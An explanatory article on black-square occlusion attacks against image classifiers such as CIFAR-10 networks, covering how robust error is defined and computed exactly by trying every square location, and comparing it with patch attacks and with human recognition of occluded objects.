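# Black-square occlusion attacks on image classifiers and their exact evaluation by grid search

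## Occlusion attacks and the terms used to measure them

An occlusion attack covers part of an image so that an image classifier, a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, picks the wrong class. The cover may be a real object, such as a sticker on a road sign, or a change to the pixels of a digital image. The black-square attack, also called the black-mask attack, is a simple digital attack in which the attacker sets one small square of pixels to black and chooses only where the square goes. Because the square's size and colour are fixed, each image has a limited number of attacked versions, and a researcher can run the classifier on all of them to find the worst case exactly.

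Few attacks can be evaluated exactly. Most research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) deals with far too many possible alterations to try one by one, so researchers have to estimate how bad the worst one is.

### What a classifier takes in and puts out

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers that give the strength of red, green and blue. The main experiments with black squares use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Every image measures 32 by 32 pixels, so it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A black pixel is three zeros. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They do not overlap, so each image has one right answer. SUVs count as automobiles, only big trucks count as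 trucks, and pickup trucks appear in neither class. Researchers train a classifier on 50,000 of the images and test it on the other 10,000, which include 1,000 from each class, so random guessing would get about 90% of them wrong.

The classifiers are neural networks. *Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 paper by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues on fooling face recognition, treats such a network as a differentiable function from images to probabilities. For CIFAR-10, the network takes in 3,072 numbers and outputs ten probabilities that add up to one. A photograph of a frog might yield 0.90 for "frog", 0.06 for "bird" and small remainders for the other eight classes. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. If an attacker pushed "frog" down to 0.40 and "bird" up to 0.35, the prediction would still be right.

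The prediction alone does not show how close the network came to a mistake, so researchers also use a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss is about 0.11 at a probability of 0.90, 0.92 at 0.40, and 3.0 at 0.05. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, to reduce the average loss over the training images.

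"Differentiable" means that one can calculate how fast the loss changes as any number in the system changes. Training uses this rate for the parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and calculates the rate for each of the 3,072 pixel values. These rates form the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the gradient's entry for some red value is 2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. This calculation holds only for small changes, and turning a bright pixel black is a large one. The gradient can therefore suggest where a black square would raise the loss, but it cannot confirm that it would.

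### Standard error and robust error

The standard error of a classifier is the share of unaltered test images that it gets wrong. The robust error is the share of test images for which at least one allowed alteration, including no alteration at all, produces a wrong answer. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, give it a formula which, with the attack's size left out of the notation, reads:

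$$\mathrm{Err}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in T(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its true class, and $f_\theta$ the classifier with parameters $\theta$. The perturbation set $T(x)$ contains all the altered versions of $x$ from which the attacker may choose. The zero-one loss $\ell$ is 0 if the prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong. Its maximum over $T(x)$ is therefore 1 if at least one altered version fools the classifier, in which case the image counts as lost. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this maximum over pairs of image and true class. On a test set, this average is the fraction of images that are lost.

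If a classifier gets one of ten unaltered test images wrong, and an attacker can alter three of the other nine so that it gets those wrong too, its standard error is 10% and its robust error is 40%. Robust error can never be lower than standard error, because the perturbation set always includes the unaltered image. When the attacker's budget is zero, the set contains only the unaltered image, so robust error equals standard error.

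Many papers report robust accuracy, which is one minus the robust error. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, equivalently defines it as the probability that a classifier classifies an image correctly and keeps its answer under every allowed alteration.

The formula compares the classifier's answer for every altered image with the original label $y$. This makes sense only if the label still applies after the alteration. If a square hid the whole frog, it would be unfair to expect the answer "frog". The formula also measures the worst case, because the attacker chooses the square separately for each image, knowing how the classifier will respond. If the robust error is 40%, the error rate for randomly placed squares could be far lower.

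Even when the maximum is exact, the robust error measured on a test set is an estimate, because the expectation covers all the images the classifier might meet and the test set is only a sample of them. With 10,000 images and a robust error near 30%, sampling error can shift the result by roughly one percentage point either way.

### Why the maximum is usually an estimate

The most studied attack changes every pixel slightly. In the common CIFAR-10 version, each of the 3,072 values may move up or down by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference people can hardly see. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) also uses this version. Counting only whole steps, each value away from the ends of the scale has 17 possible settings, so an image can have up to 17 to the power of 3,072 altered versions. That number has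 3,780 digits, so nobody can run a classifier on all of them.

Researchers instead search for a high loss by climbing towards it. In projected gradient descent, the standard method, the attacker moves every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the allowed range, and repeats. But the loss has many separate peaks, and reaching one reveals little about the height of the others. To examine how much this matters, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the climb from 100,000 random points for each of five example images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The final losses lay close together, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that the method rarely misses a much higher loss, at least on networks like theirs, but they acknowledge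 that isolated higher peaks may exist that none of the climbs reached.

When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have missed a better perturbation, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, points out. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, because anyone can check that it misclassifies the altered version. Attacks can therefore understate the robust error but not overstate it. As *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains, if an attack succeeds on 30% of images, at most 70% can be robust.

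To make estimates of robust error more reliable, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks into one procedure, AutoAttack, and counted an image as lost if any of the four succeeded. They had found classifiers on which some of the attacks failed badly while another worked well. Salvatore and colleagues ran AutoAttack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a standard error of 5.22% and measured a robust accuracy of 0%. That estimate is effectively exact, because robust error cannot exceed 100%. Estimates are less certain for networks that resist attacks better. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained for robustness kept an accuracy of 46% against their strongest attack, so its robust error was at least 54% and could have been higher.

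Certificates bound the true robust error from above. A certificate is a proof that no attack in a stated set changes the prediction for a given image. Brau and colleagues note that deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-complete for common networks, which means that no known method is fast on all instances. Current tools mostly use proofs that succeed on some robust images and fail on others. The true robust error then lies between the share of images that attacks have broken and the share that proofs have failed to certify. For black squares there is no gap, because the perturbation set is a finite list and a computer can check every entry.

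Adversarial training uses the same maximum. For each training image, a search looks for the altered version with the highest cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the average of these losses. The zero-one loss is unsuitable for gradient-based training because it changes only when the prediction flips, so it provides no useful gradient. If the search misses the version with the highest loss, the network is trained on a weaker attack than the definition requires.

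### From eyeglasses and stickers to a black square

Early work on adversarial examples assumed an attacker who could edit the digital input directly. Someone trying to fool a face-recognition camera can change only their own appearance. Sharif and colleagues therefore computed a colour pattern that misled the network, printed it, and fixed it to eyeglass frames. Three of the researchers wore such glasses and escaped recognition in at least 80% of attempts. Impersonating a chosen person was less reliable. One wearer passed for the actress Milla Jovovich about 88% of the time, but another passed for the actor Clive Owen only 16% of the time.

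In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In all of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car, their target classifier misread it as the sign they had chosen. They had noticed that position affected the strength of the attack, so they first computed an alteration over the whole face of the sign, using a penalty that favours changing few pixels. They then confined the stickers to the regions where the changes were concentrated.

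Defending against glasses and stickers one at a time is awkward. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019 preprint; ICLR 2020), Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik tested two leading defences against three well-known physical attacks and found that neither helped much. The defences were adversarial training against small changes to every pixel and randomized smoothing, in which the classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of the image. The researchers then described a general rectangular occlusion attack, in which the adversary places a small rectangle somewhere in the image and fills it with the most harmful pixel values. They used approximate searches to find such rectangles and trained classifiers against them. These classifiers also resisted the physical attacks well. This result is the best reason to study the rectangle attack, because the training had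 included no glasses or road-sign stickers.

A rectangle that can have any contents still has too many versions to list, so Clarysse and colleagues made it solid black. On CIFAR-10 they used a square of 2 by 2 pixels, 4 of the image's 1,024, and described the attack as a simplification of the one by Wu and colleagues. They used it in a study of adversarial training as an example of an attack that removes information about the object itself. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) presented a version of the study at ICLR under the same title, but moved the material on black squares to an appendix for lack of space.

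A black square is a crude model of a sticker. A real sticker's appearance changes with distance, angle and light, and its edges rarely line up with the camera's pixels. Eykholt and colleagues designed their method to handle these difficulties. Robust error for black squares therefore measures errors on digital images and is only suggestive evidence about objects in the street. But because the square's colour and size are fixed, the attacker chooses only its row and column.

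## The black-square attack defined

Let $x$ be an image of $N$ by $N$ pixels whose colour values run from 0 (black) to 1, and let the location $(i,j)$ be the row and column of the square's upper-left pixel. The attack multiplies every pixel inside the $m$-by-$m$ window that starts there by zero, and every pixel outside it by one:

$$x^{(i,j)}=M^{(i,j)}\odot x,\qquad M^{(i,j)}_{a,b}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i\le a\le i+m-1 \text{ and } j\le b\le j+m-1\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

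The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry, and the same mask $M$ applies to red, green and blue. On a CIFAR-10 image, a 2-by-2 square changes at most 12 of the 3,072 numbers. The perturbation set collects the masked images for every location, together with the original:

$$T_m(x)=\{x\}\cup\{x^{(i,j)}:\ 1\le i,j\le N-m+1\}$$

### Counting the locations

A square of side $m$ covers $m$ columns, so its left edge can be in any column from 1 to $N-m+1$. Its top edge can be in any row in the same range, so there are $(N-m+1)^2$ possible locations. For $N=32$ and $m=2$, that is 31 × 31 = 961.

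Clarysse and colleagues say that testing one image takes 900 runs of the classifier. They may have rounded, or they may have counted $N-m$ positions per side, which gives 30 × 30. If their code also used only 30 positions per side, it skipped 61 locations along the bottom and right edges, and their robust errors could be slightly too low.

The count assumes that the whole square lies inside the image. Cutout, a training technique that blanks a random square in each training image, doesn't require this. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) allows the centre of the square to be any pixel, so part of the square may extend past the border, and reports that this was critical to good performance. If a 2-by-2 attack square could extend past any border, $(N+m-1)^2$ = 1,089 placements would touch the image. Each of the 128 extra placements would blacken either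 one corner pixel or two adjacent pixels along an edge.

Some images have fewer than 961 distinct attacked versions, because a square that covers only black pixels changes nothing. Testing the duplicates wastes a little time but does no other harm.

### What the attacker controls

The attack uses a single square of fixed size and colour, with its edges on the pixel grid. Relaxing any of these rules quickly lengthens the list of possible attacks. Two 2-by-2 squares would give 461,280 pairs of locations. One square in any single colour would give about 16 billion versions, since a pixel can take 256³ colours. If each of the square's four pixels could have its own colour, there would be 2⁹⁶ versions at every location, a 29-digit number.

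An attacker can try all 961 locations by submitting images and reading the predicted classes, without access to the network's parameters, gradients or probabilities. If the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly, the attack succeeds whenever the predicted class changes.

### When zero is not black

The formula sets raw pixel values to zero, but a programmer can easily mistakenly zero the pixels after normalisation. For many networks, the software first normalises the image by subtracting each colour channel's average over the dataset, $\mu$, and often dividing by its standard deviation, $\sigma$. With both steps, the network receives $z=(x-\mu)/\sigma$. Setting $z$ to zero sets $x$ to $\mu$, so the square is the dataset's average colour instead of black.

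The code for Wu and colleagues' face-recognition network subtracts 129.2, 104.8 and 93.6 from the three channels, on a scale from 0 to 255. Setting a pixel to zero after this step therefore produces a muted mid-tone with those three values. A black pixel has the values −129.2, −104.8 and −93.6 after the subtraction.

For cutout, the average colour is a better choice than black. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* advises normalising the data about zero so that the blanked squares barely disturb the averages that the network computes during training. An evaluator who reused such code for an attack and searched every location would get the exact robust error for squares of average colour, which could be higher or lower than the error for black squares. This is because a black square changes nothing on a black cat but a great deal on a white ship, while a mid-tone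 square is visible on both.

Applying the mask before normalisation makes the square black, as does filling the square with $-\mu/\sigma$ afterwards. To check the code, one can undo the normalisation on a masked image and look for a block of zeros.

### Why a larger square can do less harm

A 3-by-3 square hides everything that a 2-by-2 square inside it hides, plus five more pixels. To a person, the larger square can only make the object harder to see. But a network computes its answer from all the pixels, so blackening those five may push the answer back towards the true class.

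For example, suppose a 4-by-4 greyscale image is all white, so that each pixel has the value 1. A classifier adds up the four central pixels, subtracts the twelve border pixels and adds 10. It gives the right class if the result is positive. On the unaltered image the result is 4 − 12 + 10 = 2, which is right. A 2-by-2 black square over the centre removes the 4 and leaves −2, which is wrong. A 3-by-3 square has four possible locations, and each covers the whole centre and five border pixels, so the result is always 0 − 7 + 10 = 3, which is right. The attack therefore succeeds on this image with a 2-by-2 square but not with a 3-by-3 square.

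$T_3(x)$ does not generally contain $T_2(x)$, because a 3-by-3 mask produces the same picture as a 2-by-2 mask only if the five extra pixels were already black. The maximum over one set therefore does not bound the maximum over the other. Clarysse and colleagues make the same point about motion blur, another of their attacks. The strongest blur is not necessarily the worst for a neural network, so at test time they try every level of blur up to the limit.

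If the attacker may use a square of any size up to $m$, the set of allowed masks for a larger $m$ contains the set for a smaller one, so robust error cannot fall as $m$ grows. The number of masks is the sum of the counts for each size. For squares of at most 2 × 2 on a CIFAR-10 image, it is 961 + 1,024 = 1,985.

| Side of the square | Share of a 32 × 32 image | Locations for this side alone | Masks for all sides up to this one |
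|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 0.39% | 961 | 1,985 |
| 3 | 0.88% | 900 | 2,885 |
| 4 | 1.56% | 841 | 3,726 |
| 5 | 2.44% | 784 | 4,510 |

Clarysse and colleagues' results are best read as covering only 2-by-2 squares. They restrict the masks to "at most 2 × 2", but elsewhere they describe a patch of exactly that size, and their figure of 900 runs is much closer to 961 masks than to 1,985.

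On average, larger covers seem to fool classifiers more often. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted ready-made adversarial patches onto photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, trying every second pixel as the position. At a width of 10 pixels, a patch designed to suggest a plate worked from at least one position on 69% of the images that the network had classified correctly. This rose to 79% at 25 pixels and 84% at 50. For a guitar patch, the figures were 71%, 82% and 94%. The patterns were designed at 50 pixels, so shrinking the patches may have weakened the patterns as well as reducing the area covered. Single images may also be exceptions to the average, and exact evaluation has to count those.

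### Rectangles, patches and Square Attack

Black squares are one of many kinds of occlusion. *OccRob* (2023), a method for verifying networks under occlusion, sorts occlusions by shape, size, colour and position. The colour can be uniform or vary from pixel to pixel, and the occlusion can align exactly with the pixels or lie between them.

How hard a network is to check can depend on whether the rectangle has one colour or many. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, studied networks whose hidden units output only +1 or −1. If the location is fixed and the whole rectangle has one grey value $c$, the input to each unit in the first hidden layer is a linear function of $c$, so the unit flips at at most one value of $c$. Between neighbouring flips, no unit's output changes, so one test per interval covers every grey. In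 their worked example, two units receive $2c+2$ and $2c+3$. They flip at −1 and −1.5, so three tests suffice. The total work for all locations grows polynomially with the size of the image and the network.

Goyal and Dutta prove that the problem becomes NP-complete if every covered pixel can have its own value. Their proof uses a rectangle as large as the image, so it applies to covered areas that grow, and a patch of four pixels could still be manageable. A black square has a fixed colour, so the evaluator needs only one test per location on any kind of network.

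Wu and colleagues use a rectangle of fixed size and optimise its contents. They tested rectangles of 7 by 7 and 10 by 5 pixels on 32 by 32 images of traffic signs, covering about 5% of the image. Optimising the contents at every location would have been too slow, so they first slid a plain grey rectangle over the image to find where it raised the loss most. They then kept that position and used projected gradient descent to fill the rectangle with adversarial noise. The first step is close to a black-square attack, but with grey instead of black. The best place for a grey rectangle may not be the best place for an optimised one, so the result is only an estimate of the strongest attack.

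In a general patch attack, the attacker can put anything at all inside the region. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, a defence that comes with certificates, write the attacked image as

$$x'=r\odot z+(1-r)\odot x$$

where $r$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, and $z$ is the attacker's content. Setting $z$ to zero gives the black square. Every black-square image is therefore also a patch image of the same size, and a maximum over the larger set cannot be smaller:

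$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{black squares}}(\theta)\ \le\ \mathrm{Err}_{\text{patches}}(\theta)$$

If 2-by-2 black squares defeat a classifier on 40% of test images, 2-by-2 patches defeat it on at least 40%, and possibly far more. This lower bound is guaranteed only if the patches can go everywhere the squares can and can be fully black. A patch attack that limits how much each pixel may change might not allow a fully black patch.

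When the attacker can choose a patch's contents, larger patches are always at least as harmful as smaller ones, unlike larger black squares. A 3-by-3 patch, for example, can imitate any 2-by-2 patch inside it by copying the original image in its other five pixels. The robust error for 2-by-2 black squares is therefore also a lower bound on the robust error for free-content patches of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and so on. However, a classifier that withstands every black square may still misclassify an image with a coloured patch.

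Square Attack is a different method with a similar name. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for attackers who can see the classifier's score for each class but not its gradients. In its main version, every pixel value in the image may change, but only by a small amount $\epsilon$. The search starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour value shifted up or down by $\epsilon$. It then picks a square window at random, shifts each colour channel inside it up or down by $\epsilon$, and keeps the change if the true class's score falls relative to the highest score among the other classes. The windows shrink during the search, which can take up to 10,000 steps. The squares are steps in the search, and the finished alteration is a faint pattern over the whole image, whereas a black square changes a small number of pixels by any amount.

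Andriushchenko and colleagues mention earlier work that used black rectangles to create adversarial occlusions, so the idea predates the experiments of Clarysse and colleagues. Clarysse and colleagues added a theory of how such attacks interact with training, and that theory depends on the notion of a directed attack.

### Directed attacks

A directed attack uses its allowed perturbation to remove information about the true class. The term is easy to confuse with "targeted", which means designed to produce one particular wrong answer. A black-square attack is untargeted because any wrong answer counts as a success.

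Clarysse and colleagues illustrate directed attacks with an artificial dataset. Each input is a long list of numbers. The first is 6 for one class and −6 for the other, and the rest are random noise unrelated to the class. A directed attacker can change only the first number, by up to 4 in either direction. Changing it from 6 to 2 removes two thirds of the signal, but the number is still positive, so the true class is the same. They call an attack consistent if it never changes the true class. An undirected attacker, who can divide a limited amount of change among all the numbers, might use nearly all of it on the noise if the classifier had wrongly learned to rely on the noise.

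Their preprint gives a general test for whether an attack is directed. For any classifier with a low standard error, the test compares the alteration of an image that is worst for that classifier with the one that is worst for an ideal classifier that always knows the true class. In a directed attack, the two alterations are closely aligned. The conference version describes directed attacks more loosely, as attacks that reduce useful information about the class regardless of the model.

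Clarysse and colleagues count black squares as directed attacks because a square placed on the object covers part of what identifies it, while people can still name the object. But a square may also land on the background. The preprint therefore describes mask attacks as only "strongly biased" towards the signal, and adds that these attacks may find the signal only when the search for the worst location is exact. To cover such cases, Clarysse and colleagues extend their theorem to an attacker who can divide a fixed total change among all the numbers in the list. The most damaging choice puts the whole change on a single number, and they show that the result is the same as for an attacker who can change only the signal.

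This is a reasonable model of a small square that could go anywhere and ends up on the object. It does not establish that black squares on photographs pass the preprint's test, which would require an ideal classifier for photographs. The model is weakest when the network relies on the background. If the network recognises ships largely by the water around them, the worst square may cover water rather than the ship.

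## Why people still see the class and a classifier may not

### When a changed answer counts as a mistake

Robust error counts every wrong answer on a masked image against the classifier. This is fair only if the attack is consistent, meaning that the right answer stays the same wherever the square goes. Clarysse and colleagues point out that an ideal classifier would then have the same error with and without the attack.

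The artificial dataset shows how robust error can rank a useless classifier above a perfect one when the attack is inconsistent. The class is the sign of the first number, 6 or −6, and the attacker's limit of 4 is too small to reverse it. If the limit were 7, the attacker could turn every 6 into −1 and every −6 into 1. The perfect classifier, which uses only the sign, would then have a robust error of 100%. A classifier that always gave the same answer would be right half the time, so its robust error would be 50%. No classifier could do better, because the attacker could also set the first number to 0 in every input and leave only noise.

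Whether people still see the class depends on how much of the object a black square can hide. A 2-by-2 square hides 0.39% of a CIFAR-10 image. Wu and colleagues used larger rectangles, a 7-by-7 one that hides 4.8% of a road-sign image and a 70-by-70 one that hides 9.8% of a 224-by-224 photograph of a face. A square can hide a much larger share of the object than of the image. If a distant bird fills a 6-by-6 block of pixels, a 2-by-2 square can hide 11% of the bird.

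Clarysse and colleagues kept their squares to 2 by 2 so that a square could not cover everything that identifies the object. To show that the class survives, they present one masked image from each of the ten classes and say that a person can easily classify them all. They base this on their own inspection, not an experiment with human subjects. Consistency requires the class to remain readable at every location in every image, and the 10,000 test images have 9.6 million masked versions. Even if the ten pictures were a random sample of these, finding all ten readable would only show, with 95% confidence, that no more than about a quarter of the masked versions are unreadable. The claim is plausible because so few pixels are missing, but research on human vision supports it better than the ten pictures do.

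### How well people recognise partly hidden objects

Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, tested people on 325 objects from five categories (animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles). They made 40 partial versions of each object by revealing randomly chosen parts, for a total of 13,000 images, and showed each image for 25 to 150 milliseconds. People named the right category 80% of the time with about 35% of the object visible, and 59% of the time with about 10% visible. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

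In a separate experiment, people did better with objects partly hidden behind a black surface than with objects whose parts were missing. A visible cover probably helps because viewers can see that something is in front of the object and that the object continues behind it. People also coped well with partial views of unfamiliar shapes, so familiarity with animals and chairs does not fully explain the results.

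In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) compared people with neural networks at recognising objects from 23 classes. They cropped the objects out of video frames, where real occluders such as leaves and fences often partly hid them. Twenty people classified a selection of the images by answering a series of narrowing questions, starting with broad ones such as whether the image showed an animal, so they didn't have to memorise the 23 classes. On occluded images, people were more accurate than the best type of network tested.

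Tang and colleagues' results suggest that people can probably recognize nearly all CIFAR-10 images with a 2-by-2 square on them. Their subjects got four in five right with about 65% of the object missing, whereas the square hides 0.39% of the image. The comparison is loose because Tang and colleagues removed random parts and Kassaw and colleagues took occluders where they happened to be, while a consistent attack must leave the class recognizable even at the location that is worst for a person. CIFAR-10 images are also small, so each pixel carries a larger share of the detail. A direct test would put the square on the most informative spot of each CIFAR-10 image and compare people's answers with their answers for the unaltered images.

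### Small features that decide the class

The area of a square is a poor guide to its effect when the class depends on one small detail. In Wu and colleagues' examples, a 7-by-7 rectangle filled with adversarial noise makes a classifier mistake a 45 speed-limit sign for a 30 sign, and a stop sign for a yield sign. The two attacks would affect people very differently. A stop sign has a distinctive outline and colour and a word on it, so a small cover leaves plenty of evidence. A 45 sign differs from a 35 sign by only one digit, and if the rectangle covers that digit, nobody can tell which sign it is.

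Faces also have small decisive features. Wu and colleagues show two faces on which the attack placed a 100-by-50-pixel rectangle over the eyes or the upper lip. The network misidentified each person as a different actor, and the researchers acknowledge that the rectangles also make the faces harder for people to recognise. Some errors in such an experiment may therefore be due more to missing information than to a weakness of the network.

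Clarysse and colleagues' experiments include a similar case. Besides CIFAR-10, they used infrared images of two hand gestures, a pointing index finger and an "L" sign, which differ mainly in whether the thumb sticks out. Their largest training squares were 25 by 25 pixels, about 1.6% of a 200 by 200 image, but a square that hid the thumb would hide most of the difference between the two classes.

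Most CIFAR-10 classes differ in many ways at once. A truck and a frog, for example, differ in shape, colour and surroundings, and four black pixels cannot hide all of these differences. Cats and dogs are harder to tell apart, and at this resolution the square could cover an eye or the tip of a muzzle, which may take up only a pixel or two. The attack is therefore best described as consistent for nearly all images, with possible exceptions among small objects and look-alike animals.

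### Errors that no classifier can avoid

When a mask does remove the class, even a perfect classifier must make some mistakes. Suppose two images $x$ and $x'$ have different true classes, and the attacker can turn both into the same picture. The classifier has to give that picture a single answer, so it loses at least one of the two images. If a test set of $n$ images contains $k$ such pairs, with no image in more than one pair, then every classifier satisfies

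$$\mathrm{Err}(\theta)\ \ge\ \frac{k}{n}$$

Suppose a test set of 1,000 road signs includes 200 "35" signs and 300 "45" signs that look the same apart from the first digit. A square that covers this digit makes them all identical. They form 200 pairs of one "35" and one "45", so no classifier can have a robust error below 20%. If a real classifier has a robust error of 26%, better training could reduce it by at most 6 percentage points.

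For 2-by-2 squares on CIFAR-10, this error floor is practically zero. Two masked images can be identical only if the originals agree at every pixel outside the two squares. The squares cover at most 8 pixels in total, so the originals would have to match on at least 1,016 of their 1,024 pixels. Photographs of a cat and a dog almost never match so closely, so the visible pixels still determine the class in principle. This does not show that anyone can train a classifier to make full use of those pixels, especially from few training images.

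The unavoidable error is harder to work out for large occluders in photographs. Kassaw and colleagues point out that even an optimal model may lose accuracy when part of the object disappears, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that a network is fragile. They call a model robust if its accuracy does not fall much faster than necessary, and they use human accuracy to estimate how much of the fall is necessary. Human error gives only an upper limit on the unavoidable error, because a machine might find evidence that people miss. If people misread 10% of a set of occluded images, for example, the unavoidable error on that set is about 10% or less.

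### What the square removes and what it adds

On CIFAR-10, then, most errors under a 2-by-2 square are failures of the classifier, and there can be many of them. Ordinary networks that Clarysse and colleagues trained on 500 images changed their predictions on 43% to 50% of the test images. The square removes evidence and adds a black patch with four straight edges, which rarely appears in ordinary photographs. Either change, or both, could cause the errors.

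Suppose a network gives an image a score of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.6 for "dog". If one eye contributes 0.7 to the cat score, a square over the eye lowers that score to 1.3 and the answer becomes "dog". A square over plain fur might hide nothing useful but still change the answer if it resembles a dog's nose. If it adds 0.6 to the dog score, "dog" wins by 2.2 to 2.0. Robust error counts the image as misclassified either way, without distinguishing between the causes.

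One way to separate the effect of losing pixels from the effect of what covers them is to keep the same pixels hidden and change the cover. Chandler and Mingolla (2016) did this in *Mitigation of Effects of Occlusion on Object Recognition with Deep Neural Networks*, using a dataset they designed to contain heavy occlusion. As occlusion increased, the accuracy of their convolutional network fell quickly to the level of guessing, and training on occluded images only slowed the fall. They then added steps that located the occluders and filled in the covered areas. The modified network was nearly as accurate with more than 81% of the pixels covered as with none. Filling computed from the visible pixels cannot add information about the hidden ones, so most of the original loss of accuracy must have come from how the network processed the occluders, at least on this dataset.

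The influence of a blank region on a network's prediction later became known as missingness bias. It complicates studies that blank out parts of an image to learn which parts a network relies on, because the blank itself affects the result. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, ICCV 2023) cites the example of ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, which become more likely to predict "maze" or "crossword" when researchers blank out random patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

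Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute a mask's effect to the content it removes, the colour it introduces and its shape. They designed layer masking to reduce the effects of colour and shape. At each layer of the network, the method fills the hidden cells next to the boundary with the average of their visible neighbours, so that there is no sharp edge. It also passes a record of the hidden area to the next layer, so that the network computes its answer from the visible part alone.

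They tested the method on a ResNet-50 with photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They removed increasing numbers of 16-by-16 patches, either in random order or in an order based on how important each patch was for recognising the class. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of patches removed. Higher values mean that accuracy stayed higher as patches were removed.

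| What replaces the patches | Random order | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

In the random-order column, all three methods remove the same amount of content, yet layer masking scores more than three times as high as black patches. Lost content cannot explain this gap, or why black patches did more damage in random positions than on the most important parts of the image. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered patches resembling a crossword, whereas the important patches tend to lie together and form one solid area. With layer masking, removing the most important patches first does the most damage, as expected if only the lost content mattered.

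Sharp edges seem to account for part of the effect. When the researchers filled a square in the middle of a dog photograph with zeros, the output of an early part of the network showed a bright line along the square's top edge. They suggest that the sudden jump from picture to zeros triggers filters that detect edges. This is only one picture, but a wider comparison is consistent with it. Averaged over several ways of dividing the image and several orders of removal, layer masking scored 0.560 with the smooth filling and 0.450 with zeros, while plain black patches scored 0.388.

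The mask's colour can also mislead a network. When the researchers covered whole birds in black, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse, and a bee-eater as a kite or a vulture. A ResNet-50 trained on images with grey blanks handled grey and black masks far better, although for some classes, such as sunglasses, it still appeared to use the mask's outline.

These experiments removed large parts of the image, whereas a black-square attack removes very little. A single 16-by-16 patch covers 0.51% of a 224-by-224 photograph, close to the 0.39% that a 2-by-2 square covers on CIFAR-10, so the attack resembles removing one patch from the worst possible place. One patch should not be confused with a crossword, but its colour and edges could still affect the answer. To check, an evaluator could take the square that fools a classifier and refill it with the average of the surrounding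 pixels. If the classifier then answers correctly, the square's blackness or edges caused the error. If the answer is still wrong, the more likely cause is the loss of the image content under the square.

### Differences between networks, and between networks and people

Black occlusions may be especially disruptive to older convolutional networks. For their conference poster *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered about a quarter of each of 80 objects with horizontal lines, either black or coloured to blend in with the object or the background. Standard convolutional networks such as ResNet performed significantly better with the blended lines than with the black ones. The colour made little difference for newer convolutional networks or for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every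 patch to every other.

Tang and colleagues found that people, by contrast, benefit from seeing a black cover. They also compared people with convolutional networks on the same partial objects. They trained a simple classifier on the networks' outputs for whole objects, then tested it on partial ones. The networks were comparable to people at full visibility but clearly worse when less than 40% of the object was visible. Training one network further on the whole objects did not help at low visibility.

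Tang and colleagues attribute the human advantage to recurrent processing, in which signals travel back and forth between brain cells instead of passing through once. When they interrupted this processing by showing a burst of visual noise after the picture, people became much worse at recognising partial objects, while whole objects were affected only at the shortest display times. Electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients also recorded later responses to partial objects than to whole ones. Adding recurrent connections to a network restored its performance on partial objects. *Beyond core object recognition*, which combined behavioural tests with recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, also concluded that recurrent processing plays a major role in recognising occluded objects.

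But a machine may not need recurrence to do well. Kassaw and colleagues found that vision transformers, which normally process an image in a single pass, were only modestly less accurate than people on occluded objects. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite results in which transformers kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image randomly blacked out. The networks in Clarysse and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments were all ResNets and VGGs, which are older, convolutional designs. Black occluders seem to affect these kinds of network most, so a transformer trained on the same images might give different results for black squares.

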